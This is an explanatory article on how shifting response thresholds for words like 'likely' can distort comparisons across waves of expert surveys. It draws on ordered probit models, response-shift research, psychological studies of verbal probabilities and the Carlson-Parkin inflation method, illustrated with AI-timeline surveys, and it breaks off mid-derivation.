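# Drift in response thresholds across repeated expert surveys

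## How a belief becomes a survey answer

Expert surveys collect specialists' judgments on matters that nobody can yet observe, such as next year's inflation or the date at which machines will match human workers. Many organisers repeat their survey every year or every few years to track how expert opinion changes, and each round is called a wave. An answer such as "likely" need not stand for the same degree of belief in every wave, although anyone who compares waves assumes that it does. Each expert has some point at which "about even" turns into "likely". Threshold drift occurs when those points move between waves, so that the answers change even though the experts' expectations have not.

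Suppose a survey asks AI researchers whether machines will be able to do a certain job by 2035. In the first wave 30% answer "likely", and two years later 45% do. The researchers may have grown more confident, but they may also have become willing to answer "likely" at a lower level of confidence.

A researcher's latent belief is the expectation she holds before she picks an answer, and the organisers never see it. A response threshold is the level of belief at which she switches from one answer to the next. An article from the World Economic Forum (2014) gives the example of a woman who calls herself "pretty happy" between 60 and 80 on her private scale and "very happy" above 80. Economists call such a rule a reporting function. Her neighbour may be exactly as happy but put the boundary at 70, so the two will give different answers if their happiness is between 70 and 80.

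Survey results also depend on who answers. A repeated cross-section puts the same questions to a new sample in each wave. One example is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts first ran in 2016. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, both the 2016 and the 2022 wave went to people who had recently published at NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and almost all the questions were identical. A panel returns to the same respondents in each wave. The Forecasting Research Institute launched one in June 2025, and its report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), covers three completed waves, each with a different focus. A panel avoids comparing answers from different people, but it doesn't by itself prevent drift, because a respondent can change her threshold between waves.

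### The ordered probit

The usual statistical model of all this is the ordered probit. It began in biostatistics with Aitchison and Silvey in 1957, and two political scientists, McKelvey and Zavoina, brought it into the social sciences in 1975, as Jackman recounts in *Models for Ordered Outcomes* (2000). The model treats latent belief, x, as a quantity that varies across experts along a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean m and standard deviation s. Thresholds c₁, c₂ and so on cut the line into segments, one for each answer. An expert gives answer k when her x lies between cₖ₋₁ and cₖ; the lowest answer has no floor and the highest no ceiling. The share of experts who give answer k is then

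share(k) = Φ((cₖ − m)/s) − Φ((cₖ₋₁ − m)/s)

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal curve that lies below z.

In the puzzle, only the threshold for "likely" matters. If 30% of experts lie above it, it is 0.52 standard deviations above the mean belief. If 45% lie above it, it is 0.13 above. So the distance from the mean to the threshold shrank by 0.40 standard deviations, but we can't tell from the two percentages whether the mean rose by 0.40, the threshold fell by 0.40, or each moved part of the way.

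Let x be the log-odds of the event (the logarithm of the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not), with s equal to 1 and the median expert at 50% in the first wave. The threshold for "likely" is then 63%. Two explanations fit the same rise in "likely" answers, and a newspaper would report the same headline for both. Under one, the median expert now believes 60% instead of 50%. Under the other, she still believes 50%, but experts in general now say "likely" from 53% upwards.

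No cleverer calculation can help, because adding any constant d to the mean and to every threshold leaves every share unchanged. Each difference in the formula becomes (cₖ + d) − (m + d), which is still cₖ − m. Greene (2013), in *Models for Ordered Choices*, makes the same point about the model's intercept and its lowest threshold. The scale is also undetermined, because multiplying m, s and all the thresholds by the same positive number leaves the shares unchanged too. Jackman describes how an estimation program would then keep moving forever around a "plateau" of equally good solutions.

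Statisticians get off the plateau by convention, usually by setting the lowest threshold to 0 and s to 1. For a single wave this is harmless, because any other choice would describe the same answers in different units. With two waves, the choice of what to hold fixed becomes an assumption about the respondents. *Ordinal Modeling* (Betancourt, 2025) describes the common procedure for comparing conditions, which is to estimate the thresholds in a baseline condition, hold them fixed, and let the latent distribution move. An analyst who applies it to the two waves above will report that belief rose by 0.40 standard deviations. An analyst who instead holds the distribution fixed and lets the threshold move will report that belief did not change. Both models fit perfectly. Because the first analyst assumed there was no drift, the result cannot be used as evidence against drift.

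More answer categories help a little. Let the survey offer "unlikely", "about even" and "likely", with first-wave shares of 30%, 40% and 30%, and work out what several different changes would produce:

| What happened between the waves | Unlikely | About even | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first wave) | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Mean belief up by 0.40 | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| Both thresholds down by 0.40 | 18% | 37% | 45% |
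| Only the threshold for "likely" down by 0.40 | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Mean belief up by 0.32, spread 61% wider | 30% | 25% | 45% |

Uniform drift, in which all thresholds move together, still cannot be detected. Lopsided drift can produce changes that a rise in average belief alone cannot explain, such as a 15-point gain for "likely" that comes entirely from "about even". But a rise in the average together with more disagreement among the experts can explain that gain, as the last row shows. With four or more answers, the normal curve can no longer fit every pattern, so a researcher can test the assumptions of a normal curve and fixed thresholds, but only together. Betancourt proves the general result that stretching or squeezing the belief scale in any way that keeps its order leaves the shares unchanged, as long as the thresholds are transformed in the same way.

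Which of two averages is higher can depend on the choice of scale. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, showed that the ordered probit can rank the average happiness of two groups only if the groups have exactly equal variances; otherwise some relabelling of the scale reverses the ranking. The last row of the table is an example. Stretching the pessimistic end of the scale far enough makes the average belief in the second wave the lower one, although the median expert is still more confident than before. This is a reason to prefer medians in expert surveys, but drift affects medians as much as means. Bond and Lang also tested the hypothesis that different groups share a reporting function, and their tests consistently rejected it.

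The model gives every expert the same thresholds. Real experts' thresholds differ, but this matters little for comparing waves. An expert answers "likely" when her belief exceeds her own threshold, so her answer depends only on the gap between the two. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) notes that in additive models the distinction between a personal threshold and the error term "is a matter of normalization". If personal thresholds are normally distributed and unrelated to belief, their variation only increases s. Waves can then be compared as long as the mix of generous and strict experts stays the same, but the comparison is distorted if the typical threshold moves.

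### What could break the tie

Some outside fact has to pin down either the beliefs or the thresholds, and there are a few places to look for one.

Asking several questions in the same survey can partly separate changes in belief from drift in thresholds. If experts use one cut-off for "likely" throughout, drift shifts their answers to every question by the same amount, whereas news about the world usually affects some questions more than others. Suppose the answers moved up by 0.40 standard deviations on question A and by 0.10 on question B, and beliefs are equally spread on both. Belief in A must then have risen by 0.30 more than belief in B, however much the thresholds drifted. The size of the drift remains unknown, because ten questions give ten observed movements but leave eleven unknowns (ten changes in belief and one drift). Researchers could calculate the drift if they had one question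 on which belief had surely not changed. A related limit applies even when researchers don't assume a normal distribution. *Multivariate Ordered Discrete Response Models with Lattice Structures* (2025) gives conditions under which the gaps between neighbouring thresholds can be identified from data on several ordered answers, but the analyst must still fix one threshold, directly or indirectly, to locate the whole set.

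A reference case is a hypothetical situation that the organisers describe in the same words in every wave and ask experts to rate. Because the situation stays the same, if more experts call the outcome "likely" in the second wave, their thresholds have probably moved. This works only if experts read the description the same way in both waves and apply the same cut-offs to it as to the real question.

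Numerical answers can help pin down the thresholds. Jackman's notes give an example from Krehbiel and Rivers's study of United States senators' 1977 votes on the minimum wage. The proposals were $2.90, $3.05 and $3.15 an hour. A senator who votes sincerely picks the proposal nearest to the wage he prefers, so the thresholds are the midpoints, $3.025 and $3.10. Because these are known dollar amounts, the model can estimate the average preferred wage and the spread around it in dollars too; the spread was about ten cents. A survey gets some of the same benefit when it asks for a probability rather than a word, because everyone answers on one printed scale. ESPAI asks respondents for pairs of years and probabilities for the timing of AI milestones, as Adamczewski explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). An expert may still be careless about what 60% means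 to her, and her answer doesn't show which event she had in mind.

Researchers can also use known outcomes. Once deadlines have passed, they can count how often the events that experts called "likely" happened. If 70% of the events called "likely" in early waves happened, but only 55% of those in later waves did, experts may have lowered their threshold, or they may have become worse at forecasting. Researchers therefore need an assumption about accuracy to infer anything about thresholds from the count. For a milestone thirty years away, the count comes too late to be useful.

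### Four causes of a changed answer

So far the choice has been between belief and threshold. In a real survey two further causes can produce the same 15-point rise.

The organisers hope to measure changes in belief. An expert sees new results and revises her expectation, which then crosses an unchanged threshold.

Drift in the strict sense occurs when an expert's thresholds change. Her expectation is the same, but she now uses a different word for it. People differ widely in what they mean by "likely", so this is at least possible.

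A change in a respondent's milestone criterion, the standard she uses to decide what would count as the event, is harder to spot. ESPAI asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A researcher may at first take "every task" to include plumbing, but some years later, after working a lot with AI coding tools, think mainly of desk work. She is now forecasting an easier event, so her answer becomes more confident even though neither her view of the technology nor her use of "likely" has changed. In the ordered probit this looks like a rise in m, so even perfect knowledge of the thresholds would not reveal it. Survey organisers can also change the criterion by changing the question. AI Impacts warns that Zhang and colleagues altered many questions in their 2019 survey, including the definition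 of HLMI, so many of its results are not directly comparable with those of 2016 or 2022.

A survey's results can change because different people respond, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 20% of university researchers and 60% of company researchers answer "likely" in every round. If a quarter of the sample are company researchers, the overall figure is 30%. If five-eighths are, it is 45%. ESPAI's organisers take some care over who responds. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, they wrote to every author they could contact from a set of top publication venues and hid the topic in the invitation. But they also experimented over the years with recruitment details such as payment, which could alter who replies. A panel, which surveys the same people each time, avoids most of this problem, although some people drop out.

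One published comparison shows how hard it is to separate the causes. In a 2016 survey, researchers put a 50% chance on an AI writing a New York Times bestseller by 2059; in the 2019 survey, which Zhang and colleagues published as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the date was 2034. Zhang and colleagues suggest that advances in language models may explain the shift, which would make it a change of belief. That is plausible, but the two surveys had different samples, and respondents may have changed their criterion for what counts as an AI "writing" a bestseller. A change in how they understood a word like "likely" can hardly be responsible, because they were giving a date for a stated probability. It is hard to attribute the whole 25-year shift to one cause on this evidence, and the same caution applies to the later fall in AI timelines.

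### Response shift

Health researchers have argued about these distinctions for decades under the name of response shift. The term comes from education research. In 1979 Howard and colleagues evaluated a training course meant to reduce dogmatism and found that participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although in interviews the course came across as beneficial. Howard's explanation was that people had changed the internal standard by which they judged their own dogmatism. Sprangers and Schwartz (1999), in *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research*, carried the idea over to patients, some of whom report a stable or even improving quality of life in the course of a life-threatening disease. They divided response shift into three kinds, and Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, give an example of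 each:

- Recalibration is a change in the respondent's internal standard. A man rates his back pain at 5 out of 10, then suffers a kidney stone, and afterwards rates the same back pain at 3.
- Reprioritisation is a change in the weight of the parts that make up the thing rated. After a car crash that leaves lasting disability, friendships may count for more in a person's quality of life than physical functioning.
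- Reconceptualisation is a change in what the thing is. After a depressive illness, a patient may come to count exhaustion as part of mental health, having thought of it as physical before.

Vanier and colleagues define response shift as any case in which change in the thing the questionnaire was meant to measure does not fully explain the observed change. They now use the three to explain how this can happen, rather than treating them as response shift itself. The revision suits forecasting surveys because it separates the discrepancy from its cause, and a researcher may well detect the discrepancy without knowing the cause.

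Recalibration and reconceptualisation matter most for forecasts. Recalibration is threshold drift, and reconceptualisation is a change in the criterion for a milestone. Reprioritisation has little effect when the question concerns one well-defined event. It can affect answers about a composite such as HLMI if respondents come to care more about some tasks than others when they judge whether machines have mastered "every" one, which also amounts to a changed criterion. The scheme concerns changes within a person, so it does not cover changes in who answers the survey.

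Howard also proposed a remedy called the then-test, which asks people at the second wave to rate their earlier state again by their present standard. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives the example of an imagined patient who scored his pain at 8 before treatment and 5 after it, but now thinks the earlier score should have been 6. By a constant standard he improved by one point, and the other two points of apparent improvement come from recalibration. The organisers of an expert panel could ask the same sort of question about old forecasts, but it would be a weak instrument. Vanier and colleagues list recall bias and the framing and order of questions among the rival explanations that researchers must rule out. They also describe a theory that people reconstruct their past state from their present one and a hunch about how much they must have changed. AI researchers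 who have just lived through several surprising years have an obvious reason to assume they changed a lot. The health literature is also not always strict about ruling out alternatives. *Response shifting*, a review of 14 qualitative health studies, found that all 14 inferred response shift, although 10 acknowledged that something else might explain the results.

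## How people choose the word "likely"

Recalibration can distort an expert survey only if experts' cut-offs for words such as "likely" change. Psychologists have studied these words for more than half a century, mostly by asking people to turn them into percentages. They know a good deal about how much people's interpretations differ and how context alters a word's meaning, but very little about how one person's usage changes over several years.

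### Where the boundaries lie

In March 1951 a US National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence agencies' joint assessment for policymakers, called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), recalls that the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had about 65% in mind, which startled the chairman, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

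People agree more about "likely" than about many other expressions of probability. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, surveyed the vocabulary of intelligence reports and found general agreement about "probable" and some equivalents, but much disagreement elsewhere. Kent's own list treats "likely" as a synonym of "probable". Lichtenstein and Newman found in 1967 that people put "likely" at 72% on average. An appendix to *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), a paper on language models, pools the human studies and reports averages of 85% for "very likely", 20% for "unlikely" and 12% for "very unlikely", each from more than a thousand answers. These averages are rough because the pooling gave extra weight to prominent studies, but *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 24 health studies, found nearly the same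 average for "very likely", 84%.

Individual answers are much less consistent. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025), a Scottish study, members of the public gave figures for "likely" ranging from below 10% to 100%. Ten of the 19 professional avalanche forecasters put it at 50% or less, and one thought that "triggering is likely" meant an avalanche on 8 slopes out of 100. On average, though, forecasters and the public gave similar figures. *Words or Numbers?* (2025), an experiment with phrases used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), also found that people translated the phrases into widely varying numbers, and questions whether a median can represent everyone who reads a phrase.

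Budescu and Wallsten (1995) report in their review, *Processing Linguistic Probabilities*, that people agree most about words for near-certainty, near-impossibility and even odds, and least about the words in between, including "likely" and "unlikely". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that people translate negative phrases into numbers less precisely than positive ones, regardless of any effect on the average.

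A figure such as 72% describes the typical meaning of "likely", not the threshold for choosing it. Budescu and Wallsten represent a word's meaning for one person by a membership function, μ(p). It is 0 for any probability p that the word cannot describe and 1 for a perfect example. Someone who always picks the best-fitting answer switches from "about even" to "likely" at the probability c where

μ_even(c) = μ_likely(c)

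If the two curves have the same symmetrical shape and are centred on 50% and 72%, they cross at 61%, close to the 63% in the earlier example. With "unlikely" centred on 20%, the boundary between it and "about even" is 35%. If the organisers remove "about even" from the questionnaire, "unlikely" and "likely" meet at 46%, so an expert who believes the probability is 50% must answer "likely". Her threshold for "likely" has fallen from 61% to 46%, although the words mean the same to her as before. Fillenbaum and colleagues found something similar in 1991, when they added phrases such as "very likely" and "almost certain" to a short list. The central meaning of "likely" did not change, but for some events people less often considered it the best word.

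Real membership functions vary in shape. In one of Budescu and Wallsten's experiments, 67% of the curves for "unlikely" had a single peak and 25% fell steadily from the bottom of the scale. Someone with a steadily falling curve would consider a 1% chance a very good example of "unlikely", while someone whose curve peaks at 20% would want a stronger word for it.

### How steady one person is

For a comparison of waves, steadiness within one person matters more than differences between people.

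Several studies asked people to translate the same words more than once. Johnson and Huber tested army personnel, Budescu and Wallsten tested psychology students and staff, and Mullet and Rivet tested children aged 9 to 15. All three teams found far more variation between people than within them. Jaffe-Katz, Budescu and Wallsten (1989) drew the same conclusion from the few studies that let them separate the two kinds of variation.

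Even for one person, a word can cover a range of probabilities. When Wallsten and colleagues asked for the lowest and highest probability that a phrase could describe, the typical person's range was about 10 percentage points wide for "almost certain" and more than 50 for "possible". A person can be vague in this way and still be stable, if she gives the same wide range every time.

The results differ when people choose the word themselves. In 1988 Budescu, Weinberg and Wallsten showed 20 people 11 spinners, discs with a coloured sector whose size gave the chance of winning. Each person described every spinner six times. The true probabilities varied when the same person used the same word, and in about half of the cases this variation was larger than the variation between people. A survey respondent also starts with a belief and looks for a word, so this experiment is a better guide to surveys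 than the translation studies. But its participants could use any phrase, and they used 111 different ones. They would probably have been more consistent with only three or five answers to choose from.

This kind of unsteadiness differs from drift because the threshold varies around a fixed level. It only widens the spread s, as differences between people do. If beliefs have a standard deviation of 1 and the threshold has a standard deviation of 0.5, the combined spread is √(1 + 0.25), or about 1.12. A true rise in belief of 0.40 will then look like a rise of 0.36. Random instability therefore makes two waves look more alike than they are. A false trend appears only if many experts' thresholds move in the same direction.

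Almost nothing is known about whether that happens over years. Budescu and Wallsten cite about eight studies in which people translated words on more than one occasion, but don't say how far apart the occasions were. Even short-term consistency is disputed. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, cites several earlier reviews that found people internally consistent, but also other work that contests this because the meaning of a phrase depends so heavily on context. No published study appears to have brought the same people back after several years and had them choose among the same words for the same events.

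Long archives are poor evidence of drift in thresholds, because word counts don't show why a word became more common. Kesselman (2008), in *Verbal Probability Expressions in National Intelligence Estimates*, traced which probability words American estimates used from the 1950s until after the attacks of September 2001. If "likely" became more frequent, thresholds may have fallen, but analysts may instead have faced more probable events, or new analysts may have replaced old ones.

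The best evidence that the meaning of "likely" has stayed stable is indirect. Lichtenstein and Newman found an average of 72% for the word in 1967, and Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, still gives around 70% as its usual meaning. General usage therefore does not seem to have moved far in half a century. This is little evidence about AI researchers, who answer questions about a fast-changing field and whose thresholds could move by ten points without showing up in such an average.

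### What could move thresholds between waves

Most of the relevant experiments give people a word and ask for a number. That number may reflect the reader's own beliefs about the event as well as what the word means. A higher number for "likely" in some context therefore does not necessarily mean that forecasters in that context must consider an event more probable before they use the word.

The best-studied influence is the base rate, meaning how common the event usually is. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986), in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, had students read pairs of forecasts that differed only in the event's base rate, as judged by a separate group. For example, students gave "probable" snow in the North Carolina mountains a higher probability in December than in October. The effect averaged more than 11 percentage points across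 nine terms. It was strong for words such as "likely" and "possible" and much weaker for "improbable".

A drift of eleven points would be large, since a ten-point fall in the threshold was enough to produce the whole rise in "likely" answers in the earlier puzzle. But the students compared situations chosen for their contrast, and an expert's sense of what is normal presumably changes more slowly.

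Taken at face value, the result means that thresholds rise as an event becomes familiar. An expert who has watched machines pass one milestone after another would need more confidence than before to call the next one "likely". This drift would make repeated surveys understate a real rise in confidence rather than show a false one.

These results may not show that forecasters' thresholds move. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox noticed that the numbers readers gave looked like an average of the word's meaning and the base rate. Readers would produce that pattern if they combined the forecaster's word with their own knowledge of the weather, even if the forecaster's threshold stayed the same. Shapiro and Wallsten later analysed readers one by one and suspected that the averaging came from pooling different people. They also found that base rates affect how people read numerical forecasts, which is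 evidence against the idea that the effect is limited to words.

*Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (Patt and Schrag, 2003) describes an experiment with the opposite result. Participants were given a traveller's chance of catching malaria as a number and picked a phrase for it. Those who believed the trip was to Calcutta chose stronger phrases than those who believed it was to Honolulu, who chose terms such as "quite unlikely". The threshold for a strong word was therefore lower where the disease was more common. People's own expectations may again have influenced their answers, since malaria sounds more plausible in Calcutta. An expert in a forecasting survey has only her own expectation to report, so neither result applies directly to such surveys. The base rate can probably move thresholds, but the direction is uncertain.

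Severity raises the same difficulty. Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, asked people what probability a doctor had in mind when using a phrase such as "slight chance" of warts, stomach ulcers or skin cancer. On average, people read a higher probability into the phrase when the condition was more serious. Serious illnesses also tend to be rarer, and a low base rate has the opposite effect, so the two influences are hard to separate. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites three studies, including Weber and Hilton's, that found an effect of severity after controlling for base rates. But Merz and colleagues found that some phrases received lower numbers for worse outcomes, and Sutherland and colleagues found that cancer patients read a phrase much the same way whether the side effect of a transfusion was illness or death.

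Weber and Hilton's result, if read as evidence about thresholds, would mean that experts must think a catastrophe more probable than a milder outcome before they call it "likely". Researchers who start from the number find the opposite. People shown the same odds, anywhere from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000, judge them to be higher for hazards that could end in a catastrophe. The avalanche forecasters fit this pattern, and one suggested explanation is that some of them regard even a 10% chance of triggering an avalanche as high. The second kind of evidence deserves more weight because survey respondents also start with a belief and then choose a word. If AI researchers came to see a possible outcome as more dangerous, they might call it "likely" at a lower probability than before, and the survey would make them look more pessimistic than they were. Weber and Hilton also found strong effects of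 context that neither severity nor the base rate explained, so an analyst who corrected for both would still miss those effects.

Other questions in the same survey can affect an answer as well. The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed range-frequency theory in the 1960s to explain how people use ratings such as "small" and "large". According to the theory, a person's rating of an item depends on where it falls within the range of the items she is judging and on its rank among them:

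rating = w × (x − lowest)/(highest − lowest) + (1 − w) × (share of the other items below x)

Let w be one half. An expert judges five AI milestones and privately gives them chances of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 60%. The 60% milestone is at the top of both the range and the ranking, so it gets the maximum rating of 1. In the next wave, the organisers replace the middle three with easier milestones, which she puts at 70%, 80% and 90%. The 60% milestone is now 0.625 of the way up the range and ranks above only one of the other four, so its rating falls to 0.44. If she divides the rating scale equally among "unlikely", "about even" and "likely", her answer drops from "likely" to "about even", though her belief about that milestone has not changed.

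Thresholds rise when the other items become more probable. This could happen without any change to the questionnaire if progress in AI made most of the milestones look closer. The effect may be weaker for "likely" than for "large", because "likely" has some fixed meaning of its own and "large" has almost none. The closest evidence comes from experiments on fictitious diseases. Participants who read that a disease was common in one group, such as men, felt that women were less vulnerable to it, which could conflict with what they knew about the actual rates in women.

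The number of possible outcomes has a related effect. Tsao and Wallsten found that "even chance" fitted 50% best when there were two possible outcomes but 25% when there were four. Words for high probabilities also fitted lower values better with four outcomes than with two. People seem to treat 1/n as the neutral probability when there are n outcomes, so the threshold for "likely" should fall when a question mentions more alternatives. An organiser who changed "Will this happen by 2035?" into a choice among four periods could lower the threshold without meaning to.

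A respondent may also choose a word for the impression it will make. Probability phrases have a direction. "There is some chance" draws attention to the event happening and "it is not certain" to its failing to happen, even where both would suit the same number. Kent complained about colleagues who wanted to write that something "may well" be so, which let them hint at odds their evidence could not support. Budescu and Wallsten describe an experiment by Erev, Wallsten and Neal in which people chose vagueness on purpose. One member of a seven-person group saw a spinner and reported the chances of three outcomes, and three others then each placed a bet. The reporters used words instead of numbers more and more often when the group earned most if the bets differed, but not when it earned most if everybody bet the same way.

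That experiment examined the choice between words and numbers, not how confident people must be to use a particular word, so applying it to thresholds is an inference. An expert who fears looking alarmist will need more confidence before answering "likely" about a disaster, while one who fears failing to warn will need less. A profession can shift from one fear to the other within a few years.

Experts who are cautious in general, and don't want to be wrong in either direction, choose "about even" more often. This raises the threshold for "likely" and lowers the one for "unlikely". In an ordered probit with three answers, that change is indistinguishable from a fall in s, so the analyst would report that experts had come to agree more when they had only become more cautious.

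### Professional standards and printed ranges

Professions have tried to settle the matter by decree. Kent's chart from the early 1950s put "probable" at 75%, "give or take about 12%", and several bodies now publish a range for "likely":

| Standard | Range for "likely" |
|---|---|
| Kent ("probable") | 63–87% |
| US National Weather Service, for rain and snow | 60–70% |
| IPCC | 66–100% |
| European Food Safety Authority | 66–90% |
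| NATO | 60–90% |
| US intelligence agencies today | 55–80% |

If respondents adopted one of these standards between waves, their thresholds would move towards its lower limit. The standards differ enough to matter. In the first wave of the earlier example, about 25% of experts would answer "likely" if they used the IPCC's lower limit of 66%, and about 42% would if they used the American intelligence limit of 55%.

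People who use a standard definition of a probability word at work may not apply it to other questions. The Weather Service allows its forecasters to say "chance" only for probabilities of 30%, 40% or 50%. But when Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox gave medical examples to professional weather forecasters, the forecasters read "chance" as 39% on average for a sprained ankle and 18% for a life-threatening reaction to a flu shot. In *A review of human linguistic probability processing*, Wallsten and Budescu (1995) conclude that meanings "cannot be legislated". That is slightly too strong, since the forecasters were working outside their own field and nobody had told them to apply the official definitions there. The result does show that years of using a standard at work need not fix a person's thresholds for other questions. AI researchers have no comparable standard.

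Kent had trouble getting his chart accepted even inside one organisation. Some colleagues hung it on the wall, others laughed at it, and he soon gave up the idea of printing it in the back of every estimate.

Printing the numerical range next to a word like "likely" works better than expecting people to remember it. When Budescu and colleagues tested this with sentences from IPCC reports, readers who saw the range beside each phrase came closer to the panel's intended meaning than readers who had the definitions in a separate table. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to intelligence reports, with 924 participants. The researchers put the official range in brackets after the word, in a pop-up tooltip or in a linked table, or left it out. Each participant gave the range of probabilities a word conveyed, and the researchers measured how much it overlapped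 with the official one. Putting the range in brackets worked substantially better than the usual practice of keeping the definitions elsewhere.

Overlap with a standard depends on the width of each person's range as well as its position, so the result doesn't show exactly how much the spread among readers narrowed.

The order of word and number also affects how people interpret a probability. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes experiments in which Jenkins and colleagues compared "unlikely", "20% chance", "unlikely [20% chance]" and "20% chance [unlikely]". People who saw the word alone or first tended to pick outcomes at the extreme end of what was possible, or beyond it. When the number came first, followed by the word, answers were spread fairly evenly on both sides of the correct one. When the word comes first,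 as it naturally would in most questionnaires, it seems to influence answers more than the number does.

All of these experiments tested readers, whereas a survey needs respondents to put their own beliefs into the right category. Printed ranges should help there too, perhaps more, because they turn the threshold into an instruction. An expert who puts the probability at 58% and sees "likely (60–90%)" on the form knows that she should choose a lower category. As long as she follows the form, her threshold can move only if the organisers change the numbers. ESPAI prints such ranges in some of its questions. None of the experiments above followed respondents across survey waves, so we can only guess how closely experts keep to a printed range over several years. Asking for both a word and a number would provide a check on this.

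## Estimating moving thresholds in economic surveys

Economists have been converting worded answers into numbers since the 1950s. Central banks want to know what rate of inflation people expect, but many surveys ask only whether inflation or the price level will rise, stay the same or fall. Such questions keep voluntary questionnaires quick to fill in, and some economists think people answer them more reliably than questions about exact figures. Carlson and Parkin published the most widely used conversion method in 1975, building on an idea Theil worked out in 1952. The method needs a figure for the response threshold, so its users have had to ask whether thresholds stay fixed. They have a great advantage over people who study AI timelines, because official statistics later show what inflation was.

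### The Carlson-Parkin method

The method is an ordered probit with three answers. The latent belief is the change a respondent expects, for example in the inflation rate over the next six months. She answers "higher" if she expects a rise of more than d percentage points, "lower" if she expects a fall of more than d, and "about the same" otherwise. As before, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of these expectations. If D is the share who answer "lower" and U the share who answer "higher", then

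D = Φ((−d − m)/s)

1 − U = Φ((d − m)/s)

The inverse of Φ turns a share back into a position on the standard normal curve. Applying it to both lines gives two numbers that an analyst can work out from the answers alone:

a = Φ⁻¹(D) = (−d − m)/s

b = Φ⁻¹(1 − U) = (d − m)/s

Subtracting a from b leaves 2d/s, and adding them leaves −2m/s. It follows that

s = 2d/(b − a)

m = −d(a + b)/(b − a)

Answers that use a word such as "likely" do not determine the position or the unit of the belief scale. In economic surveys, "no change" is a natural zero, and assuming that both thresholds are equally far from it fixes the position, so only the unit, d, remains unknown.

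If 50% of respondents answer "higher" and 10% answer "lower", then b is 0, a is −1.28, and m equals d, because half the respondents are above the upper threshold and the middle respondent is exactly at it. If the threshold then drifts from 1 point to 1.5 between two waves and the answers stay the same, the correct estimate of the mean expected rise also goes from 1 point to 1.5, and an analyst who keeps d at 1 will miss the increase.

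Drift can also make expectations appear to change when they have not. Suppose expectations stay as they were in the first wave, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.56, while the threshold rises from 1 to 1.5. The share answering "higher" falls from 50% to 37%, and the share answering "lower" falls from 10% to 5%. An analyst who still uses a threshold of 1 gets a mean of 0.67 and wrongly reports that expectations have fallen by a third.

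In general, the reported mean is the true mean multiplied by the assumed threshold and divided by the true one. A wrong assumed threshold can't turn an expected rise into an expected fall, and it causes no error when "higher" and "lower" are equally common. It is therefore less harmful than the uniform drift that can affect "likely", where both thresholds move in the same direction. If both thresholds here moved up by 0.3 points, the method would put the mean 0.3 points too low, whatever the answers were.

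### Assuming that people forecast correctly

Carlson and Parkin chose d so that respondents would be right on average. Let q stand for −(a + b)/(b − a), which the analyst calculates for each wave. The mean expectation in that wave is then d × q. Making the average expectation over all waves equal to the average change that actually occurred gives

d = (average actual change)/(average q)

Economists call this assumption unbiasedness. Because the analyst has adjusted the series so that people forecast well on average, nobody can use it to test whether they do. The assumption can also produce a negative threshold, which makes no sense. Suppose experts kept expecting inflation to rise while it was falling, so that the average q was 0.2 and the average actual change was −0.1 points. The formula then gives a threshold of −0.5, which turns every wave in which most experts answered "higher" into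 an expected fall.

This has happened with real data. Henzel and Wollmershäuser (2005), in *An Alternative to the Carlson-Parkin Method for the Quantification of Qualitative Inflation Expectations*, applied the method to the World Economic Survey, a quarterly poll of about 1,100 experts in 90 countries run by the Ifo Institute in Munich. They used the waves from 1991 to 2004 for six large countries. In three of those countries a single wave gave an extreme result, so they also calculated the threshold without it:

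| Country | Threshold, in percentage points | Threshold without the extreme wave |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.27 | – |
| Japan | 0.72 | – |
| Italy | 0.65 | −8.19 |
| France | −0.61 | 1.94 |
| United Kingdom | −0.94 | −0.66 |
| United States | −0.23 | – |

A negative threshold is meaningless, because it puts the boundary for "higher" below the boundary for "lower". In the American case, the threshold came out negative because experts kept predicting higher inflation in the early 1990s, when inflation was falling, and the method reversed their answers to make them correct on average.

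The Italian and French figures went wrong for a different reason. In July 1996, all 16 experts on Italy expected inflation to fall. The formula can't handle a share of 0% or 100%, so Henzel and Wollmershäuser added small artificial shares to the empty categories. In October 2000, 13 experts on France answered "higher", 7 "lower" and only one "about the same". When hardly anyone chooses the middle answer, the model's estimate of the spread of opinion is very large relative to the threshold, and here the mean expected rise comes out at nearly six times the threshold. One wave out of more than fifty then determines the result for the whole period. Larger samples would have reduced this problem, but not the American experts' bias.

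Much research has tried to fix such failures by replacing the normal curve. *A critical re-examination of the Carlson-Parkin method* (Lolić and Sorić, 2018) tested 2,688 versions of the method for measuring inflation expectations in the euro area. Changing the distribution improved forecasting accuracy only slightly, while the unbiasedness assumption and the number of answer categories mattered far more.

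### Letting the thresholds follow inflation

Seitz proposed in 1988 that the thresholds should be free to move, and free to differ in size. Call the lower threshold L and the upper one H. The same algebra as before gives the mean expectation in wave t as a weighted combination of the two:

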